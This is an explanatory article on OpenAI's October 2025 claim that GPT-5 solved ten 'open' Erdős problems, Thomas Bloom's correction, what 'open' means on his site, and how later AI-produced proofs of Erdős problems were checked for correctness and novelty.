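# OpenAI's October 2025 Erdős problems claim and the checking of its May 2026 unit distance disproof

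## Erdős problems and what it means to list one as open

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things. Mathematicians remember him almost as much for the questions he asked, which they call Erdős problems, as for the theorems he proved. Since 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, has gathered these problems on erdosproblems.com, where each has a number and a label such as "open" or "proved".

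In October 2025, OpenAI staff members wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open on that website. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is Problem 90 on the site.

Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote the October post that began the dispute, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, wrote a similar one. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke did the searches behind the posts. Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, has since gone on leave to work for OpenAI, and Sellke was already working there on leave from a university post. Bloom publicly corrected the posts.

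### Erdős, his prizes and Bloom's list

Erdős lived for years out of a suitcase, staying with one friend after another. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he rattled off problems in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world. He published more than 1,500 papers, so the problems ended up widely scattered. Partial lists existed before Bloom's, including UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, which has 170 entries on graphs alone.

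Erdős offered cash prizes for many problems and paid them out of his own pocket. A minor question might earn $10 or $25, and one he thought important or hard could earn thousands. The amounts are a rough guide to how hard he thought a problem was, though Bloom warns in the site's FAQ that Erdős was not always consistent. The site shows the highest amount on record. About 100 of the listed problems are known to carry a prize. Bloom does not pay the prizes himself; since Erdős's death, the Combinatorics Foundation has paid them, and only after a reputable journal has published the solution.

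Bloom began the list in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to remember which problems had been solved and which had been forgotten. He put a couple of hundred problems online, using ChatGPT to write the site's code. Quanta Magazine reports that he hoped modern techniques would settle the more obscure questions and leave a core of hard and interesting ones. He does not try to include every Erdős problem. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published problem list or offered money for it, and some entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated. Where the original wording was unclear, Bloom rewrote it.

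In August 2025, at the suggestion of colleagues, he added a comment section, and people began using the site to work on the problems together. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument on Problem 1102. Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thought he had found a flaw in it, but van Doorn persuaded him to drop the objection the same day.

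### Searching, proving and checking

One way to learn the answer to a listed problem is to search the literature for an answer that somebody has already published. Mathematicians usually follow citations from paper to paper, or try to guess the phrase an earlier author would have used. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper led by OpenAI, points out that one can instead paste the problem itself into a language model.

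The other way is to work out a proof, an argument that leads without gaps from accepted axioms and known theorems to the statement. A disproof shows that the statement is false, often by giving a counterexample.

Traditionally, other mathematicians then check the proof by reading it, as journal referees or interested colleagues. The newer method is to write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows by the rules. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of AI systems in which a submission passes only if it proves exactly the statement the organisers wrote and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, counted 17 listed problems with Lean solutions in December 2025, and Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives 318 for 17 October 2026.

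A computer can only check a proof against the statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem. Alexeev came across many misstated problems. The Lean version of Problem 480, for example, mistakenly required m to be nonzero instead of n. Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, found a "counterexample" that relied on the mistake and did not apply to the intended problem.

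Lean also cannot determine whether a proof is new. Shortly after the comment section opened, Tao solved Problem 987 and wrote out his solution in Lean, largely by hand. His mathematics and the computer's check were both correct, but he did not know that Erdős had already solved the problem.

### Three senses of "open"

A problem listed as open on Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, may already have been solved. Every open problem carries a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and a warning that papers unknown to him may solve the problem in part or in full. The site's FAQ has a blunter warning: "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". The Decoder reported that Bloom repeated the point in October 2025, explaining that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a solution.

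This is the first of three meanings of "open", and it describes what one person has read. The OpenAI-led paper on GPT-5 gives a slightly more generous definition, in which the label indicates roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage.

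A stronger claim is that no published solution exists. This is hard to establish, because a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one. Some solutions are nearly impossible to find because their authors didn't know they were answering Erdős. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed Problem 707, Marshall Hall published an offhand example that disproves it. Other solutions go unnoticed because few people care about them. In *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. Howlett adds that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth sending to a journal and rarely cited afterwards.

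After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others also started to post failures, noting on a problem's page that a search with GPT-5 or another model had found no solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a note a "soft certificate", which seems about right. The note makes it less likely that a published solution was overlooked, but it is no evidence against an unpublished one. Feng and colleagues, who ran a Google DeepMind system on the 700 problems then listed as open, suspect that many unpublished solutions exist. They find it highly plausible that people had worked out even the apparently new solutions years before and had not thought them worth publishing.

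In its strongest sense, "open" means that experts have tried hard to solve the problem and failed. The absence of a published solution does not show this, because a problem can also stay unsolved for forty years if nobody works on it. Feng and colleagues found correct and meaningful answers to 13 of their 700 problems. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and Feng and colleagues concluded that all 13 had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Evidence of real effort has to come from partial results, surveys and prizes. The site itself records little about such effort. Each entry has a field where users can mark that the problem looks difficult, and in December 2025 that field read "None" for Problem 143, for which Erdős had offered $500.

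Two problems show how different these meanings can be. Problem 339 concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members of the set. The square numbers are an example with r = 4, since every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must still make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers from 1 to N, however large N becomes.

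In early October 2025 the site listed this question as open, but *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* (Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, 2003) had already shown that the answer is yes. The paper was published in a long-established journal with Erdős's name in the title, but it was still easy to miss. The question comes from a 100-page work of 1980 that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations, and somebody would have had to sort through these to find the relevant one. Searching for "Problem 339" would not have helped, because the number is Bloom's and older papers could not have mentioned it. People had discussed the problem on the site's forum without finding the solution. Sawhney thought the question looked too easy to still be open, asked ChatGPT about it, and got the reference.

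Problem 90 was also listed as open that month, and it was in fact unsolved. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's announcement (2026) quotes a 2005 reference book that calls the question "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of his bound, and he raised the sum to $500 around 1995. The Princeton combinatorialist Noga Alon heard him mention the problem in several lectures.

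Specialists were still working on the problem shortly before the disproof. According to Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, most of them believed the conjecture, partly because Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved in 2025 a bound of the expected kind for typical ways of measuring distance other than the ordinary one. Adamczewski and Bloom count the problem among the famous ones in its field, with numerous papers and partial results. With so many people following the problem, a published solution is very unlikely to have been missed, so one can say with some confidence that Problem 90 was open in all three senses until May 2026.

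### How often the label changes

Labels on the site were changing well before OpenAI took an interest. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were years old when someone found or verified them again. On 12 February 2026 Howlett reported, citing a page that Tao maintains, that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems from open to solved since October, mostly through literature search. That is around 25 a month, up from five or six, and the newer figure excludes problems whose status changed without the help of AI.

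The list itself was growing all the while. escabeche (2024), in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, gives an early count, and later ones allow a comparison:

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Not solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
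| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

The solved column gained 324 problems between the first two rows, far more than the known label changes can explain. Many problems were probably already solved when they were added to the list, so a rising total of solved Erdős problems is a poor measure of new mathematics.

The line between open and solved problems is also not entirely sharp. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion among Lean users, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which labels should count as open. Bloom replied that for many problems this is "somewhat of a matter of taste". His example was a statement that has been proved for all large numbers, so that in principle only a finite computation remains, though it may be far too long for any machine. Willems's 645 unsolved problems also include a dozen that have been shown to be impossible to prove, to disprove, or both, from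 the standard axioms of mathematics. According to Huschenbeth, the site colours such problems green, as it does the solved ones.

Since the summer of 2026, keeping the labels current has meant tracking new proofs as well as old papers. In August, Bloom selected what he considered the hardest and most interesting open problems for a set of 68 conjectures that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Yet the site's database gained only 11 solved problems in total between early August and 17 October. Some of the 17 solutions may have come after that date, but part of the gap is probably due to delay, since five of the problems that the database still counted as unsolved already had a Lean solution on record.

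## What "found solutions" meant in the October 2025 posts

The October posts began with Mehtaab Sawhney's search for an answer to Problem 339. He had long looked up Erdős problems that seemed too easy to be open, and he told Howlett that with enough searching on Google he would eventually find a solution. As a graduate student he had spent some time on Problem 490, and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question, before he came across a 1976 paper that solves it under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

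This time he needed only one query. He gave GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that works longer on each question, a screenshot of the problem's page. Sébastien Bubeck announced the find on X on 11 October, calling GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and writing that it had solved the problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago".

Sawhney then brought in Mark Sellke, and the two ran the same kind of search on every problem that the site listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, published that November, describes the method. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They ran many of these queries in parallel, partly with OpenAI's internal tools, and also had GPT-5 filter the answers. They needed nothing special apart from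 the automation, and they expect that anyone could have got similar results for a particular problem by typing into ChatGPT.

On Friday 17 October Sellke posted the outcome as an update to Bubeck's message. He wrote that he and Sawhney had used "thousands of GPT5 queries" to find solutions to ten Erdős problems that "were listed as open": 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, the second part of 883, 903, 1043 and 1079. GPT-5 had also found significant partial progress on eleven others, and they had added this to the website. One of the eleven was Problem 827, where Erdős's original paper contains an error that Sellke said was fixed in work by Martínez and Roldán-Pensado.

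Kevin Weil quoted Sellke's post a little later and wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that the model had made progress on 11 others and, according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), that they had all been "open for decades".

### Where the claim became false

"Found a solution" can mean at least three things in mathematics. Someone may have located a paper that contains the solution, worked out an argument without knowing it was already in print, or worked out an argument that nobody had published before. All three uses are ordinary, but only the last produces new mathematics. Readers need the rest of the sentence to know which one the writer means.

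| Post | What had happened | How the author described the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, 11 October | GPT-5 Pro solved one "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago" | "listed as open" |
| Sellke, 17 October | "we found solutions" to ten | "listed as open" |
| Weil, 17 October | "GPT-5 just found solutions" to ten | "previously unsolved", "open for decades" |

Sellke and Weil both wrote "found solutions", but Sellke described the problems as "listed as open", while Weil called them "previously unsolved". That difference made Sellke's post true and Weil's false, because these ten problems had already been solved even though a website still listed them as open.

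Weil's phrase "open for decades" could only have meant that mathematicians had failed to solve the problems for that long. Bloom began the site in 2023, so no problem could have carried its "open" label for decades. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage copies, argued roughly that "unsolved" meant "marked as unsolved", but that reading doesn't fit "open for decades". Mathematicians had needed only three years to solve Problem 1043, from 1958 to 1961.

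Sellke wrote that "we" had found solutions using GPT-5, but Weil also changed the wording to say that GPT-5 had found them. That change alone would have done little harm, since GPT-5 did locate the papers. Combined with "previously unsolved", however, it made a search by two mathematicians sound like a discovery by GPT-5.

### The correction and the deletions

Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of", and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough" and saw no need to describe it as something else.

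OpenAI's competitors were less kind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's line about an engineer blown up by his own bomb, or petard. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of Hyperbolic Labs, called for "better peer review" of claims that AI has made discoveries in science or mathematics, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

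Press accounts differ on one word of Bloom's reply. Nusca, eWeek and Landymore print "misrepresentation", while The Decoder and Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems”* print "misinterpretation". Bloom almost certainly wrote "misrepresentation". eWeek quotes the most of his post, from the opening "Hi", and Landymore credits The Decoder with the story but prints "misrepresentation", which suggests that he looked at the post himself. Mein-MMO's article is a machine translation from German, so its quotation has probably been translated from English into German and back. The difference matters a little, because calling the claim a "misrepresentation" faults the person who made it, while calling it a "misinterpretation" would suggest that he had only misread something.

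Weil gave this explanation himself. "I actually misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough," he wrote, adding that the result was still very cool but that he had chosen the wrong words and would delete them.

The sources also disagree somewhat on the dates. eWeek dates Bubeck's first post to 12 October, while Bubeck later dated it to 11 October. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) places the whole blunder "over the weekend". The ID number of each X post encodes when it was posted, so the links in the Hacker News thread settle most of this. Bubeck posted at 01:17 UTC on 12 October, which was still the evening of 11 October in the United States. Sellke posted at 16:42 UTC on Friday 17 October, and Weil admitted his mistake at 19:36 UTC the same day. Weil's original post quoted Sellke's, so he must have written it in the three hours between,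 and only the reaction ran into the weekend.

Most of the confusion about who deleted what comes from another post about the ten problems that Bubeck wrote that same Friday. According to one Hacker News commenter, it began by declaring that a "science revolution via AI" had officially begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that about 100,000 people had viewed it before Bubeck deleted it the next day and said that readers had misunderstood him. So Weil and Bubeck each deleted one post from 17 October. Bubeck's earlier message and Sellke's update apparently stayed up, since forum users were still quoting and linking to both after the deletions. This fits The Decoder's statement that the original posts were "mostly deleted". Nusca reports that OpenAI employees who had amplified the claim apologised.

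The following week Bubeck published a long explanation. He admitted that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and said he had been excited about AI helping researchers find and understand existing work, and was not suggesting that it was discovering results on its own. He said he had meant the line about 20 years as "tongue-in-cheek", but accepted that the moment called for a more serious tone.

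### What GPT-5 found

The paper that answers Problem 339 has Erdős's name in its title, which makes it easier to find. Solutions to two other problems on Sellke's list are much harder to search for.

Problem 1043 comes from a 1958 paper that also poses 15 other problems. It concerns polynomials f in a complex variable with leading coefficient 1, and the region of the plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1. The problem asks whether there is always a straight line on which the projection, or shadow, of this region has length at most 2. If f(z) = zⁿ, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow has length exactly 2 on every line. A counterexample would be a polynomial whose region has a shadow longer than 2 on every line.

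In 1961 Christian Pommerenke showed how to get a region whose shadow on every line is longer than 2.386, by approximating a star-shaped figure from one of his earlier papers. He mentioned this in a brief aside between two theorems, and many readers overlooked it, including the person who reviewed the paper for MathSciNet, a database of summaries of mathematics papers. Most of the work was in the earlier paper, which is in German. GPT-5 translated that proof and explained it to Sawhney and Sellke, who could then verify it.

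Problem 515, from 1961, concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that are differentiable everywhere in the plane, such as polynomials and the exponential function. The problem is whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which |f| grows so fast that the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0.

A 1984 paper implies that the answer is yes, but it doesn't mention Erdős or his question. The paper studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function. The value of such a function at the centre of a circle is never greater than its average around the circle. (*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reverses this inequality.) If f is entire, then λ log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the function Erdős wanted to integrate.

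Someone searching for the formula in Problem 515 would probably not have found this, because the 1984 paper describes the same idea in different terms. Even a reader who found the paper would have needed to check its definition of subharmonic functions. The logarithm is minus infinity where f(z) = 0, so the theorem applies only if the definition allows that value. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to passages that made the intended definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

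Problem 750 stands out among the cases of partial progress because GPT-5 supplied a small step of its own. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Sawhney and Sellke consider a weaker version, in which they look for a graph where any colouring with finitely many colours gives two joined points the same colour. Any m points of the graph must also include at least (½ − ε)m of which no two are joined, where ε is a small positive number fixed in advance.

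A 1982 paper proves something slightly different. In its graphs, any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with lines running only between the groups. GPT-5 deduced that the larger group must contain at least half of these points, so at least (½ − ε/2)m points have no lines between them, which is more than enough. Sawhney and Sellke call the deduction easy, but GPT-5 made it during the search without being asked, which an ordinary search engine could not have done.

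They conclude that identifying such papers required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". That is a strong claim, and Sellke was working for OpenAI. Problems 515 and 750 give it some support, because recognising the answer meant translating between two formulations. Problem 339 supports it less, because the difficulty there was mostly the number of papers to sort through.

### How far the posts can be defended

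Sellke's post was accurate and contained clues to what he meant. It continued a message about literature search, and it credited two named mathematicians with repairing Erdős's argument in Problem 827. But a reader who did not know how Bloom uses "open" could take "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open" to mean ten new proofs, and Weil, a vice president at Sellke's own company, read it that way. Mein-MMO blames Sellke for creating the false impression. That seems harsh, though adding a word such as "published" before "solutions" would have prevented it.

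Bubeck has a good defence for his first post, which explains its joke in the same sentence. Marcus doesn't believe the claim that readers misunderstood the second post. The Decoder more specifically criticises Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. He had described the find at Problem 339 clearly six days earlier, so he could hardly claim, as Weil did, that he had misunderstood.

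Weil said that he had misunderstood Sellke. This contradicts an excuse that one Hacker News commenter offered for him, based on how X displays posts. Weil was quoting Sellke, who was quoting Bubeck, but X shows readers only one level of quotation. The commenter suggested that Weil might have had all three posts in mind and forgotten that his readers would not see Bubeck's. Even if they had seen it, "previously unsolved" would still have been false.

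Weil's mistake seems to have been honest, and he admitted it within hours. The more serious criticism is that he didn't check. In October 2025, solving ten Erdős problems at once after decades of failure would have been historic, and a short message to Sellke would have cleared up the matter. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, so the error wasn't Weil's alone. Marcus adds that some people outside the company were very quick to take the announcement at face value, and he suspects they believed what they wanted to believe.

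Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. GPT-5 named the papers in which the answers had appeared, which was the point of the exercise, and people at OpenAI falsely credited it with the solutions. But Olson writes that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own", and Landymore compares it to a pupil copying someone else's homework.

### How useful the search was

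The site listed 685 problems as open at the end of October 2025, so ten complete answers is a yield of roughly 1.5 per cent. It is hard to judge whether that is low, because nobody knows how many of the other problems had a published solution to find. Each problem also took far less effort than following citations by hand.

Reliability matters more, because language models sometimes invent references. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who contributed to the same paper, found that GPT-5 rarely made up references and that even the invented ones could lead him to real and useful work. A Hacker News commenter who uses several models reported that about half of the sources in his most detailed searches were invented. He still considered the tools hugely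 useful, because he lost only minutes on a false reference and might never have found a real one otherwise.

These reports conflict less than they seem to. A proposed answer to a precisely stated problem is fairly easy to check, and Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 filter its own results before they read them. Someone asking for all the relevant literature on a broad topic has neither advantage.

Feng and colleagues later found eight older solutions, or nine by Quanta Magazine's count, which suggests that the search was not exhaustive. Howlett gives the example of Problem 1089, which a mathematician had settled in an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper without realising it. The site already had 1,105 problems by the end of October, so Sawhney and Sellke's search probably included Problem 1089.

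Experts working by hand were also missing earlier solutions. Xu and Morrison (2025) discussed in *Erdos 707* how Marshall Hall's forgotten answer to Problem 707 came to light, five days after Weil's post. A group of authors had found their own counterexample to the problem, which carried a $1,000 prize, and came across Hall's only while writing theirs up. Other mathematicians had cited his paper without noticing what it implied.

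Terence Tao's opinion at the time was close to Bloom's. The Decoder reported in October 2025 that he saw AI's most immediate promise in speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, and that he knew of only "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions. He also stressed that human experts still had to review the output and fit it safely into real research. He was judging the models of that autumn, seven months before OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

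### The search in OpenAI's November paper

OpenAI published *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* on 20 November 2025, with Weil, Bubeck, Sawhney and Sellke among its 14 authors. Sawhney and Sellke describe the search again in the chapter "Deep literature search", this time unambiguously. They report "locating previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known". These are the same ten problems as in Sellke's post. The chapter counts ten cases of partial progress instead of eleven, because Sawhney and Sellke now describe their contribution to Problem 1041 as correcting a misprint in its statement.

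Sawhney and Sellke do not mention the October posts, Bloom's correction or the deletions, so a reader who knew only the paper would not learn that the search had ever been described differently. The paper still fully corrects the description of the work, and it adds details that the posts lacked, such as the prompts and the reasons people had missed the older papers. Oddly, Sawhney and Sellke cite the old papers behind Problems 515, 750 and 1043, but for Problem 339, which started the episode, they only link to the conversation with ChatGPT.

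The paper also distinguishes the three meanings that Weil's post had conflated, with separate chapters for rediscovered results, literature search and new results. OpenAI's announcement likewise lists "powerful literature review" separately from "novel proofs of unsolved propositions".

One of the new results settles Erdős problem 848, which was not among the ten. Sawhney and Sellke solved it by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions by Wouter van Doorn and two other commenters on Bloom's site. This is much closer to what readers of Weil's post had imagined, although GPT-5 supplied only part of the solution.

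Bubeck illustrates rediscovery with an experiment on gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper and asked it to improve the main theorem, which guaranteed a certain kind of good behaviour for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. GPT-5 Pro proved the same guarantee for steps up to 1.5/L. The paper's second version had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web, and its proof differed considerably from the published one, so GPT-5 Pro probably worked out the argument itself.

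Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 an unpublished question about how many parity checks (tests of whether a sum is even or odd) an error-correcting code needs to exclude every clique among n points. A clique is a set of points all joined to one another. GPT-5 at first kept giving an answer of about n, and in one of its faulty arguments it cited a forum discussion that had never taken place. When they challenged it, the model produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a construction that needs no more than that, and believed they had a complete new result.

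Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and his proof that n/2 checks are necessary was exactly the one GPT-5 had given them. They suspect the model reproduced Alon's argument without identifying its source. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a fresh conversation, it named Alon's paper.

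## How a new proof is told from a rediscovered one

Guruswami and Gopalan's proof about parity checks was correct, but Alon had proved the result first, and they would not have discovered this by checking their proof more carefully. A reader can in principle check that a proof is correct from the proof alone, but needs to know what everyone else has written to tell whether it is new.

"New" is about as ambiguous as "found" was in October, because a proof's result, argument or ingredients can each be new. The result is new if nobody has proved the statement before. The argument is new if nobody has reached that statement, or a very similar one, by the same route. The ingredients are the theorems, constructions and tricks that the argument combines, and most of them are usually old, because mathematicians build on what they know. A new argument for an old result can still be useful if it is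 shorter or explains more. A new result can also be useful even if it follows from a known method with small changes.

A correct proof can fail on all three counts, as happened with Problem 935. The problem concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides the number only once. For example, 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 72. One of Erdős's questions amounts to whether the powerful part of n(n+1)(n+2) can exceed any given multiple of n². Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues ran on Bloom's list, proved that it can. It took whole-number solutions of x² − 8y² = 1 and set n = 8y², which makes n + 1 equal to x². Both numbers are then entirely powerful, and their product is about n². In addition, y can be chosen so that n + 2 is divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

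Wouter van Doorn then pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on Problem 367, which is almost the same question. The equation is a standard tool, and Feng and colleagues consider the argument a graduate student exercise. The proof was correct, but the result, the argument and the ingredients had all appeared before.

Lean cannot detect any of this, as Tao's solution to Problem 987 showed, but it can help once an older solution has turned up. For Problem 707, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) includes Lean proofs, written by ChatGPT, of both its own counterexample and Marshall Hall's forgotten one. The proof of Hall's counterexample confirmed that it worked and that the result was therefore old.

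### Problems 333, 728 and 281

In December 2025 two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine, he said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was "the first case of an LLM fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that humans had not already solved.

The problem concerns any set A of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. The question is whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. A few hours after Barreto's post, a user called KoishiChan pointed out that Erdős himself had settled this in a 1977 paper with D. J. Newman.

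They had proved that for most sets A of a given size among the numbers up to N, B needs at least ½√N members or |A|/log N members, whichever is smaller. If A has about N^0.6 members, its share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows, but for large N, B still needs at least ½√N members. Repeating the construction in widely separated blocks of numbers gives an infinite set A for which no very thin B exists. Feng and colleagues find it puzzling that Erdős asked the question in 1980, after publishing a theorem that answers it.

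KoishiChan could reply so quickly because Feng's team already knew the answer. Aletheia had found the 1977 paper, but its output went through the whole Erdős–Newman argument and cited the paper only in the last line. Without that line, a reader could easily have mistaken the output for a new proof.

Barreto admitted the mistake and asked the site's members to search the literature harder, adding that he had now "fallen for this twice". Unlike Weil, he had a proof, but he mistakenly thought the result was new.

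On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price obtained a proof for Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Barreto used Aristotle to translate it into Lean. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem as literally stated has easy solutions with very large gaps, so people on the site reconstructed the restrictions that Erdős probably intended. Under those restrictions, the AI proof shows that for any constant C the gap can be about C log n for infinitely many n.

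The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The question then becomes whether the binomial coefficient "m+k choose k" divides "2m choose m". By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. Most values of m produce plenty of carries. The proof also excludes the few values for which one of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. A counting argument shows that some m between M and 2M satisfies both conditions for every relevant prime at once.

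Two earlier results come close to this. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translates the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics and traces where similar ideas had appeared. In 2014 Carl Pomerance had used carries in much the same way to show that, for each fixed k, m + k divides "2m choose m" for almost all m. Published solutions to another of Erdős's questions come closer, showing that the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divides "2m choose m" for almost all m, where k is a small constant times log m. Since "m+k choose k" is that product divided by k!, it also divides "2m choose m". The older result therefore covers Problem 728 when C is small, and the AI proof extends it to every C.

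Pomerance soon extended his own method. His *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* proves the divisibility for almost all m with k as large as e^(0.8√(log m)), which eventually exceeds any multiple of log m. So the older method, once applied to this question, gave a stronger result than the AI proof. Tao had written in January that, to the best of his knowledge, the AI result was not in the literature, "although similar results proven by similar methods were located". That still seems fair, because the result was new at full strength but the argument closely resembled known ones and used familiar ingredients.

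Problem 281 was nearly the opposite case. Neel Somani obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro that January, and KoishiChan then noticed that an old, rarely cited theorem by Rogers leads quickly to the answer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling the new proof nonetheless "rather different" from earlier ones. Rogers's theorem doesn't seem to be available online, so the model is less likely to have copied it. The argument was probably new, even though the result could have been derived quickly from existing work.

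### The Google DeepMind study

Feng and colleagues had to make such judgements in bulk. Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini model, attempted all 700 problems, and an AI check in ordinary language discarded most of its attempts, leaving 212. Human reviewers reduced these to 27 candidates and finally to the 13 that they considered correct and meaningful. They then sorted the 13 by what they could find in the literature:

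| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia solved the problem, and reviewers found no earlier solution | 652, 1051 |
| Aletheia solved one part, and reviewers found no earlier solution to it | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia produced a solution, and reviewers later found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Aletheia located an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

This makes four new solutions and nine old ones. The paper's abstract still gives five new and eight old, although Feng and colleagues reclassified Problem 935 after van Doorn's remark. They once believed that nine solutions were new. The number fell to four because they kept finding older work, not because of mathematical errors.

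Much of that older work was in places where few people would look. The solution to Problem 397 was essentially a question from China's team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which someone on a forum had dismissed as "too easy". A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer contained nearly all of the answer to Problem 659.

The four new solutions are fairly modest. In Problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must be at nearly n different distances from the others. Aletheia put half of the points on the horizontal axis at ±2ʲ and the other half on the vertical axis at ±3ᵏ. From any of these points, the points on the other axis form mirror-image pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than about ¾n different distances to the others. The answer to the question as the site stated it is therefore no. But elsewhere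 Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which this construction violates, so Feng and colleagues count the problem as only partly solved.

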